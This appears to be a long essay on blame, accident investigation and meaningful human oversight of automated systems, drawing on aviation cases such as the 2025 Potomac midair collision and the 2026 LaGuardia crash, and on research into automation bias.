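His acceptance was a cause of the injury, since otherwise the flights would have stayed where they were. But he couldn't have known about the missing controller, so he bears little or no blame for accepting. His employer couldn't have known about her in advance either, but it could have estimated how many faults he would miss. The 200 recommendations in a shift contain 2 serious faults on average, and he will miss 1.8 of them. Over 250 shifts a year, that comes to 450 missed faults. Most will do no harm, but it would be surprising if none did. Whoever approved the pace knew, or should have known, that an injury of this kind was likely.

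This assumes that the employer set the pace. At 20 seconds each, 200 recommendations take 67 minutes, which leaves nearly seven hours of the shift. His employer was responsible for the haste if other duties filled those hours, but he was responsible himself if he spent them on leisure.

Now change the conditions. The catch rates below are invented too.

| Conditions | Share of faults he catches | Faults he lets through per shift | His responsibility for accepting a faulty recommendation |
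|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, no staffing data | 1 in 10 | 1.8 | Slight |
| 2 minutes, no staffing data | 3 in 10 | 1.4 | Greater for faults visible on his screen, unchanged for this one |
| 20 seconds, current staffing shown | 6 in 10 | 0.8 | Moderate, since he could have seen the problem but had to be quick |
| 2 minutes, current staffing shown | 9 in 10 | 0.2 | Substantial, unless he has some other excuse |
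| As above, but he can't refuse | 9 in 10 | 2.0 | None for the acceptance, though he may have a duty to warn someone |

Time helps him much less without information, because he can't find a fault in data he doesn't have. Reviewing the recommendations at 2 minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, leaving 80 minutes for everything else he does. An employer that wants him to bear real responsibility has to pay for more staff or send him fewer recommendations.

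In the last row he recognises nearly every fault and stops none of them. Real systems often limit a person's choice without removing it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 people supervised an autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Each situation allowed six actions, but for some participants an AI system cut the choice to four, two or one. The experiment examined how responsible people felt, especially when the system was wrong. Someone with one option left may feel responsible because she pressed the button, or not feel responsible because the system selected the action. Whether she is responsible depends on whether she could have done anything else, not on how she feels.

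Finally, suppose he has the 2 minutes, the staffing data and the power to refuse, but refusing takes up his time or puts his job at risk. If every refusal requires a ten-minute report and he doubts 10 recommendations in a shift, the reports would take 100 minutes, and he has 80. He will have to accept two recommendations he doubts. That is a reasonable excuse if he accepts the two that worry him least, and a poor one if he sees that a sector is about to be overloaded and accepts the route to save himself ten minutes. If he would be fired for refusing three times in a shift, he has a much better excuse, but he is still in the position of Aristotle's captain, and some dangers are serious enough that he should refuse anyway.

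The penalty also makes whoever imposed it more responsible, because it predictably leads people to accept recommendations they doubt. That doesn't necessarily make the employee less responsible by the same amount. Jurors have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100 percent, but blame has no fixed total, so the employee and his employer can both deserve a great deal of it.

Under the original conditions, he may still be at fault for something other than accepting the recommendation. After a few weeks he must have realised that he couldn't check a recommendation properly in 20 seconds. If he could have safely mentioned this but never did, he is responsible for keeping quiet, including on the shifts when nobody got hurt. If he told his supervisor and she kept the same pace, she can't say afterwards that she didn't know.

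## Explaining accidents without excusing or scapegoating people

An investigator looking into the flight attendant's broken leg could stop at the traffic manager who accepted the bad route, or go on to the supervisor who set his pace or the executives who decided how many people to hire. Investigators have traditionally treated an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next, and traced it backwards. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson objected that such a chain has no natural beginning, so an investigator who wants someone to blame tends to stop at the first suitable person.

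One of her examples is an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, and later typed R into the flight computer instead of the full name. This selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The crew were in a hurry and nobody checked the entry. But the printed chart labelled Rozo with an R, the computer didn't show that the first beacon on its list wasn't the nearest, and the airline hadn't taught its pilots enough about duplicate codes. All of these facts help explain the mistake, and an investigator who picks only one leaves the others in place for later crews.

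### Normal accidents

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how accidents arise from the way a system's parts connect, which he set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He described a system as interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

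Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse, since each one adds parts that can interact. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept Perrow's two properties but reject his conclusion. They criticize him for considering only one remedy, redundancy (backups). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. They can do this without predicting every accident, just as a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink it.

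Air traffic control is one of Dulac and colleagues' main examples. They argue that it is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, in response to some researchers who had cited it as a complex, tightly coupled system that nevertheless runs safely. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited handovers, kept wide gaps between aircraft so that controllers have time to correct mistakes, and reserved different airspace for different kinds of flying.

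This is a good reply to the claim that such accidents are unavoidable, but organisations may still not avoid them, because wide gaps and simple designs cost money or reduce capacity. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that engineers alone can't decide how much risk to accept for the sake of other goals.

### Drift under pressure

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 how an organisation can give up its safety margins without anyone deciding to. Managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones. Both push the work towards the limit of safe operation, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. In a passage that Leveson quotes, Rasmussen wrote that "the normal efforts of many actors in their respective daily work context" prepare the way for an accident. Some ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour then sets it off.

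He applied this to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their choices affected the others'. Time lags make such drift harder to notice. Dulac and colleagues point out that an organisation can cut its safety work and have no accident for years, so the cut looks harmless and pressure for another grows.

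Rasmussen added that if one trigger had not set off the accident, another very likely would have. That is plausible for an operation already close to its limit, but hard to test in any single case. Preventing one trigger also gives people more time to notice the danger.

### A control loop from regulator to aircraft

Leveson turned these ideas into a method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. An analyst starts with a constraint, such as that two aircraft must never come closer than the minimum separation, and then asks who has to enforce it at each level of the organisation and how they would know if enforcement was weakening.

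For one block of airspace, the loop starts with the regulator, who sets the minimum separation and approves the routes. Managers at the control centre turn the rules into procedures and decide how many people work each shift. The air traffic controller instructs a pilot, who moves the aircraft. Information then has to travel back up. Radar shows the controller where the aircraft went, controllers report close calls to their managers, and managers pass the reports to the regulator, who can change the rule or the route.

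Everyone in the loop acts on a picture of what is happening at the level below, which Leveson calls a process model. The controller has a picture of the traffic, and the regulator has one of how people use the routes. Control can fail because nobody gives a necessary instruction, or because the instruction is wrong, late or never arrives. It can also fail because the person responsible for giving instructions has an out-of-date picture. The controller at Überlingen, for example, didn't know what TCAS had told either crew.

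Control can fail without any part breaking. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a false signal. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, because its engineers had been led to expect that meaning, and shut down the engines. The lander crashed, although the legs and the software had both met their specifications. In Walkerton, Ontario, control failed because feedback was missing. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water, and the private laboratories that replaced it didn't have to report contamination to the responsible ministries. About 2,400 people fell ill and seven died.

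STAMP has a weakness as an explanation of past accidents, because an analyst who knows that a constraint failed can always find some inadequate control. It is more useful if analysts can use it to find inadequate controls in a working system before anyone gets hurt.

### If the system explains everything

Explanations like these worry people who want somebody to answer for an accident. Suppose an air traffic controller misses a conflict, and an investigator explains her mistake by her workload, training and expectations, and concludes that blaming her would be unfair. But her manager was under pressure too, because he had too few qualified staff and airlines wanted more landings. If circumstances excuse her, they should also excuse him, the regulator and the legislators who set the budget. Anyone who doubts that operators choose freely has no grounds for assuming that managers do. If the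 investigator then blames the manager, he has only picked a more senior scapegoat, but if he keeps excusing people further up, nobody is left to answer for the accident.

Explaining an act does not excuse it. If it did, nobody would deserve credit for anything either, since good decisions also have causes. An excuse has to show something more specific, such as a lack of information, time or power. An operator's manager may have the same excuse as she does, so the same questions apply to him. He often has months to make a decision where she had seconds, which is a reason to expect more of him. But he may have lacked the power to change things, for example if he asked for more staff every year and never got them.

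It also treats explaining, blaming and requiring an account as one act.

| Act | What it asks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | What would have had to be different to prevent this? | Causes, however far back |
| Requiring an account | Why did you decide as you did? | Having a role that includes a duty to answer |
| Blaming | Could this person fairly have been expected to do better? | That person's knowledge and control |

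An investigator can trace an accident's causes back to a legislature's budget without blaming any legislator, and a court can convict someone whose act explains only a small part of the accident. Blame also should not depend on luck. Dulac and colleagues observe that people praise operators for departing from procedure when it works and punish them as unreliable when it doesn't.

The separation is harder to maintain in practice because all three acts rely on the same evidence and often the same witness. A controller who expects criminal charges has good reason to say little to a safety investigator.

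### How aviation keeps them apart

The international standard for aircraft accident investigations is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which ICAO maintains. Under it, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and proceedings to apportion blame or liability should be separate. Investigators may not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than the investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026) notes that the final report should appear within twelve months where possible.

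Airlines and control centres learn mostly from smaller incidents, which often become known only because somebody reports them. European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and other staff to report certain incidents within 72 hours, and protects them through what it calls "just culture". Under this principle, people should not be punished for acts or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. The definition covers "front-line operators or other persons", so a manager can claim protection on the same terms as a controller.

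An employer may not penalise staff on the basis of an incident report unless they committed wilful misconduct or severely disregarded an obvious risk. EU governments must also refrain from proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only through such a report, but this protection is subject to national criminal law. A controller is therefore better protected against her employer than against a prosecutor, who can usually open a case after a serious accident without relying on her report. Swiss and Japanese prosecutors opened such cases after the collision over Überlingen and the near-collision over Japan.

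In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and normally has priority over other agencies. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead. Lawyers can't use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual findings.

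### Whether prosecution reduces reporting

The usual argument for limiting prosecution is that people stop reporting mistakes when they fear being charged. The most often cited figures come from two small countries. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers after a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, and Dutch controllers reportedly filed about half as many incident reports afterward. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect people who reported, and reports to its air traffic control provider rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

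The Danish and Dutch cases each compare one organisation before and after a change, without a similar organisation as a control. The Danish law also made reporting compulsory and introduced a new reporting system, so we can't attribute the increase in reports to legal protection alone. The Dutch case is more relevant to the question, but reports can also fall because there is less to report.

Automatic recordings could settle this. Suppose radar data show 200 losses of separation in the year before a prosecution, and controllers reported 160 of them. The next year they report 80. If the radar still shows 200, the reporting rate has dropped from 80 to 40 percent. If it shows 100, the rate is unchanged and the airspace has become safer. (These numbers are invented.)

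The evidence gives reason to suspect that prosecution discourages reporting, but it doesn't establish how strongly or for how long. It supports protecting people who make honest mistakes much better than protecting those who are grossly negligent, since few people would voluntarily report their own recklessness under any law.

### The collision at Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

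The jet was approaching the main runway when the tower controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. Its new path crossed the river, where the helicopter was flying south on a published route. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. The instructor on board said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft becomes responsible for keeping clear of it. The controller agreed. He was then busy with other aircraft until a conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before impact.

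The controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. While the controller was speaking, one of the pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said they had the aircraft in sight, but he had probably never identified the right one among the lights of several airplanes.

The NTSB didn't use STAMP to organise its findings, but they fit its levels well.

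| Level | What went wrong with control | What the people there knew or believed |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | It put a helicopter route close to the runway 33 approach without procedures to separate the traffic, and didn't review the route regularly | It had data and warnings about the risk |
| Tower supervisor | He left one controller working both airplanes and helicopters | He recalled only one helicopter at a time in the hour before the collision |
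| Controller | He gave neither crew a safety alert | He expected the helicopter to keep clear, because its crew had said they could see the jet |
| Helicopter crew | They failed to keep clear and flew above the route's maximum altitude | They thought the jet was no threat, and the Army hadn't adequately explained altimeter errors |
| Jet crew | They had almost no chance to react, seeing the helicopter about a second before impact | Nobody in the tower had told them about it, and they were too low for TCAS to give an instruction |

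The route's ceiling was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. But keeping to the ceiling would not have made the route safe, because a helicopter at 200 feet could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet on its normal path to runway 33. Most of the Army pilots that investigators interviewed wrongly believed staying at or below the published altitudes kept them separated from airliners.

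Visual separation had become the main way of managing helicopters and airplanes together because it kept traffic moving. The NTSB found that this had gradually come to seem normal, which is close to Rasmussen's idea of drift. Every time a pilot said "in sight" and nothing went wrong, controllers had more reason to expect it to work again. Dulac and colleagues had credited the safety of air traffic control to reserved airspace and wide gaps between aircraft. Here the system provided neither and relied on one crew to find the right lights at night.

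Staffing made the problem worse. Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller was handling seven airplanes and five helicopters. 10 to 15 minutes earlier, with ten aircraft, he had felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for a second controller to take the helicopters, but one of them left and he didn't ask. His assistant was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the alert sounded. The supervisor had been at his position for more than two hours. The controllers' union contract provides for a break after two hours but doesn't cover supervisors.

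The NTSB concluded that separate controllers should have been handling the helicopters and airplanes, though it said only that the helicopter "might have" received a better warning if they had been. Some controllers told investigators that they preferred combining the positions because they then didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. In June 2024, the tower had stopped requiring staff to record why positions were combined, so nobody could establish the reason that day or use a record to ask anyone to defend the decision.

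The risk was visible well before the accident. In March 2025 the NTSB reported 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. On 85 of those occasions, more than two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators.

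The board approved 74 findings. Its statement of probable cause lists the FAA's placement of the route first, and also includes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear and the tower team's poor performance under a high workload. Investigators wrote that a standard safety alert from the controller could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. They explained his failure to issue one by his workload and expectations, but still recorded it as an omission.

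In March 2025 the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route from its charts. This simple change reduced coupling without adding a device, which supports the reply to Perrow. But the FAA could have made it years earlier, so Perrow's pessimism may still be justified about organisations, even if not about engineering.

### Who pays for Washington

The lawsuits concern different questions from the safety investigation. The widow of passenger Casey Crafton filed the first complaint in September 2025. She sued American Airlines, its subsidiary PSA, and the United States, the last over the conduct of the FAA and the Army. Her lawyers' firm, Clifford Law (2025), called the collision "wholly avoidable" and argued that all the defendants knew or should have known of the danger. Americans generally can't sue a federal employee personally for negligence at work, so the government is the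 defendant in place of the controller and the Army pilots.

The government admitted liability in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River*. Legal Newsline's *Judge on D.C. mid-air crash cases tells lawyers to shut up* reported that the government conceded the Army pilots had failed to "maintain vigilance so as to see and avoid" the jet. The families' lawyer said the government had also admitted that the FAA had failed to follow air traffic control procedure. These admissions concern the last minutes of the flight, while the NTSB listed the design of the route first among the causes. An admission can get families paid sooner, but it also reduces what the government has to explain in court.

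American Airlines denies liability. It told the court that it had complied with federal safety standards and that the families should mainly pursue the government (Chiem, 2026, *American Airlines, PSA Eye Exit In DCA Midair Collision Suits*). The Crafton suit accuses the airline of overloading its schedule at the airport. The NTSB lists airline scheduling there among the contributing factors, but a practice can contribute to an accident without breaking any rule. In August 2026 the airlines settled their claims that the government should share or cover anything they might have to pay (Chiem, 2026, *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision*). The trial is set for April 2027, according to The Independent's *Trial date set for deadliest US air disaster*.

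### What is established about LaGuardia

On 22 March 2026 an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The NTSB's preliminary report, published in April, gives no cause.

Two controllers were on duty. The senior one was coordinating the response to a bad smell on another airliner, so the second was directing ground vehicles as well as take-offs and landings. Because of delays, late-evening traffic was more than double what had been scheduled. AccuWeather's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* reports that the second controller cleared the jet to land at 11:35:07 pm and cleared the fire truck to cross the same runway at 11:37:04, when the jet was 130 feet above the ground. About eleven seconds later, he told the truck to stop. A firefighter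 heard the first call but didn't realise who it was for.

The truck's crew had conflicting instructions, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen. The controller had told them to cross, but red lights in front of them meant stop. The lights stayed on until the truck reached the edge of the runway, about three seconds before the collision. A former airline pilot quoted in WTOP News' *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026) said the truck should never have entered the runway while the lights were on, even with clearance. A former investigator said the lights may have been hard to see on wet pavement in the dark. The published facts don't show whether the crew saw the lights.

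LaGuardia also has a surveillance system meant to warn controllers of runway collisions, but it raised no alarm. The seven emergency vehicles carried no transponders, and the radar couldn't reliably tell them apart. In May 2025, ten months before the crash, the FAA had urged airports to fit transponders and said federal money was available. The Port Authority, which runs the airport, had made no equipment changes when the preliminary report came out, and its director said it would read the report first, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. Investigators have suggested that transponders could have allowed a warning, but they haven't suggested it would have come in time.

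Minutes after the collision at LaGuardia, a controller told another pilot, "I messed up." WTOP News reported in *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026) that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cautioned against pointing fingers at the controllers and blaming distraction in what she called a heavy workload environment.

The preliminary report described staffing of two controllers as consistent with the schedule, but in August KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash* cited a source close to the investigation who said that two others had gone home early. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026), also relying on unnamed sources, reported that the FAA wanted to dismiss them. If they left without permission, just culture wouldn't protect them merely because they weren't handling traffic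 at the time. But if supervisors routinely let people leave early, as Skyguide's managers tolerated the long night break, the supervisors should have to explain why.

### Who has had to answer

| Who | To whom | For what | Consequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington tower staff | NTSB investigators | Their actions and workload that night | Published criticism that identifies them by position |
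| FAA, over Washington | NTSB | The route, the missing reviews and the warnings | First place in the probable cause, and 33 recommendations |
| US Army | NTSB | Altimeter training and safety management | Named as a cause, and eight recommendations |
| US government | Federal court | Negligence by the Army pilots and the FAA | Admitted liability |
| American and PSA | Federal court | Scheduling and the operation of the flight | Claims against the government settled; trial date set |
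| LaGuardia controllers on duty | NTSB investigators | The crossing clearance and the division of work | No finding of cause yet |
| LaGuardia controllers who reportedly left early | FAA | Their absence | Possible dismissal, according to unnamed sources |
| Port Authority | NTSB and the press | Fire trucks without transponders | No finding of cause yet |

The NTSB can question an agency and publish its conclusions, but it can't punish anyone or compel the FAA to adopt a recommendation. The Transportation Department has to reply to each recommendation, and may refuse it if it gives reasons.

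The table omits the officials who received the warnings about the Washington route. The board's statement of probable cause attributes the failure to act on those warnings to the FAA as a whole. Like the sentence "Information was not shared", which Thompson criticised, it names no individuals. The statement is enough to explain the accident and recommend changes, but it doesn't establish who read the warnings, what power they had to close the route, or why they left it open. Without those facts, nobody can fairly blame or clear the officials.

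## What real human control requires

Capable people were present before both the Überlingen and Washington collisions, but they lacked either the authority or the time to intervene. Two minutes before the Überlingen collision, controllers in Karlsruhe had an alert showing that the aircraft were converging, but their rules didn't let them instruct the crews. In the Washington collision, the jet's pilots had full authority over their aircraft, but they saw the helicopter only about a second before impact.

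A promise that "a human is in control" may mean only that somebody is present, or that somebody is allowed to refuse. Neither shows that she could change the outcome. To stop a fault, she has to notice it, decide to act, and act in a way that takes effect in time:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(act, having noticed) × P(it works, having acted)

Suppose she notices 6 faults in 10, acts on 8 in 10 of those, and half of her actions work. She then stops 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, or about 1 in 4. If her employer installs an override button that always works, the last factor rises to 1 and she stops 0.48, which is still fewer than half. (The figures are invented.)

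Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong draws a similar distinction in *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article about air taxis. A machine may be able to make a decision that nobody has authorised it to make, and a person may be formally responsible for a result without having the time, information or technical means to affect it.

### Tracking and tracing

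The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners argued that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use force, and many governments agreed without settling what such control meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition they hoped would also apply to cars and other civilian machines.

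Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia keeps her indoors while a neighbour needs rescuing sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for real human control.

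The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do this reliably, meaning that it would still have responded correctly if the facts had been different. One example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

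The route software that sent a dozen flights into an understaffed sector fails this condition. The traffic manager had a good reason not to overload a controller, but the software was using that morning's staffing list, so it would have recommended the same route whether or not her colleague had gone home sick. It would have failed the condition even on a fully staffed day, when the recommendation would have been harmless.

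The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together, the two groups understand everything the condition requires, but no one person does. An airspace office could have the same problem if a software developer knows that the forecasts are poor for fast-moving storms but the manager who will answer for the delays doesn't.

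A system can meet both conditions and still do harm. If a commander knows that a weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians and uses it anyway, the weapon is under her control and she is to blame.

### Control without a last-minute decision

Neither condition requires anyone to approve or stop a particular action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, think a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control in advance, but they point out that following a procedure doesn't guarantee that a commander understands the weapon, as tracing requires.

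People can control some machines only in advance. Nobody could have approved each disconnection in the last half minute before the Iberian grid collapsed. But engineers could have controlled the protection equipment beforehand by choosing its voltage limits and checking that it kept to them.

One objection to advance control is that it covers only what designers foresaw. If the machine meets something new and harms people, it may be easy to trace the harm to a well-informed engineer, but that doesn't protect the people harmed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to find someone to blame afterwards. This answer is good enough for a machine with a narrow job that engineers can test thoroughly. But in a job as varied as a sector controller's, designers have always relied on operators to handle unforeseen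 situations, so somebody also has to be able to step in.

It is also hard to measure whether a system meets the conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track. Airlines, controllers and people who live under a flight path want different things, so anyone who measures tracking first has to make a moral and political choice about whose reasons count.

The result may also depend on the time span considered. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track their longer-term ones. For example, software might keep each evening's flights out of storms, as the traffic manager asked, but over the summer put most of the delay on one small airport.

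*Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that nobody had yet described general properties that engineers could build into a system to meet the two conditions, and it proposed four. The most useful here, and one that an employer could at least check, is that a person's responsibility should be proportional to her ability and authority to control the system.

Researchers have also begun to measure human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of how much control they felt in partly automated cars with measurements of behaviour. Using both is sensible, because a driver can feel in control when she isn't. But neither shows whether the engineers understood the car's limits. To check tracing, someone would have to read the design records and interview the people who wrote them.

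### How well people monitor

Many oversight arrangements assume that a person will watch a machine and catch its mistakes. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people do this. They had 24 non-pilots do three jobs at once on a computer: keep a marker on target with a joystick, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and watch engine gauges to catch any faults that an automatic system missed. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes. For some participants, the automation always caught 14 of the 16, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

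Participants whose automation performed steadily caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 percent for those whose automation's performance kept changing. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, and the researchers took it as evidence of complacency. Other participants, who only had to watch the gauges, caught faults very efficiently however the automation behaved.

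People can monitor automation well for a short time if it is their only job. The experiment doesn't show how they would do over eight-hour shifts when the automation fails only once a month, but they would probably do worse, because long, uneventful watching is tedious. The experiment also suggests that steady reliability, which engineers rightly aim for, makes people worse at catching the remaining failures.

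Experienced air traffic controllers have a similar problem. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave them a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. In the simulation, pilots chose their own routes and had the main responsibility for keeping aircraft apart, an arrangement that researchers were then proposing. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental work. When it was unreliable, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without the tool. A single conflict can't provide a general error rate, but the pattern should worry a reliability analyst because the person is least alert to the cases the machine misses.

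The amount of automation also seems to matter. General Aviation News (2009) reported on an experiment by Arathi Sethumadhavan, who trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with one of four levels of automation. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it were less able to detect collisions. Newly trained people may differ from working controllers, who have years of manual practice.

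More recent studies have looked at advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of these suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
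|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. No patients were at risk, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If that holds for air traffic control, a human reviewer will add less to average performance as the software improves. She might still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, which would barely change the average.

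Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop.

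### What controllers report

Cindy Hendrikse, who worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg before earning a doctorate in aviation law at the University of Cape Town, surveyed controllers about their automated tools. She described the results on allAfrica in 2026. The controllers reported complacency, overreliance and declining manual skills, and said their workload rose when automation failed. Most said their systems didn't work together properly, so they used unofficial workarounds, some of which had led to incidents such as aircraft getting too close. They said they wouldn't trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own operations already used it.

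That last answer is the most worrying for anyone who relies on controllers for oversight, because a controller can't watch for a tool's typical mistakes if she doesn't know the tool is there.

Hendrikse, the survey's author, is South African, but her respondents also worked in the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. The article doesn't state how many there were or how she found them, and it relies on people's reports of their own skill loss, not measurements of it. She began her research because South Africa had seen a rise in aviation incidents, including a 69 percent increase in general aviation accidents in 2021–2022. That increase is weak evidence about automated control rooms, because general aviation is mostly private and small-scale flying and the year before was a pandemic year.

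### Rules that make a bad system look acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that policymakers permit risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. In his view, the condition therefore removes little of the risk, while reassuring the public and making it easier to adopt algorithms that should have faced more scrutiny. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the overseer.

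Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. For example, an aviation authority that says its traffic managers will catch the software's bad recommendations would have to test how many they catch.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that lawmakers too often just add a human to an automated system. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the two halves of Fitts's list ("men are better at", "machines are better at"). Lawmakers assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, when they may have the weaknesses of both.

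Crootof and colleagues think people serve purposes in automated systems besides correcting errors, and they list nine roles. Someone may keep a service going when the machine fails, slow down a process that would otherwise go too fast, or treat the people affected with dignity. The NATS staff who typed in flight plans by hand in August 2023, for example, were replacing the software rather than checking it. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to say which role a person is meant to fill and to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

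This narrows Green's argument without refuting it. If people catch few errors, a policy that relies on them to catch errors is a bad one, even though they may be worth having for some other purpose. One of the nine roles is to serve as proof that somebody has done something about a problem, which is close to Green's complaint.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, try to make oversight specific enough to work. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having someone present isn't enough. They also divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and redesign the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce the rules.

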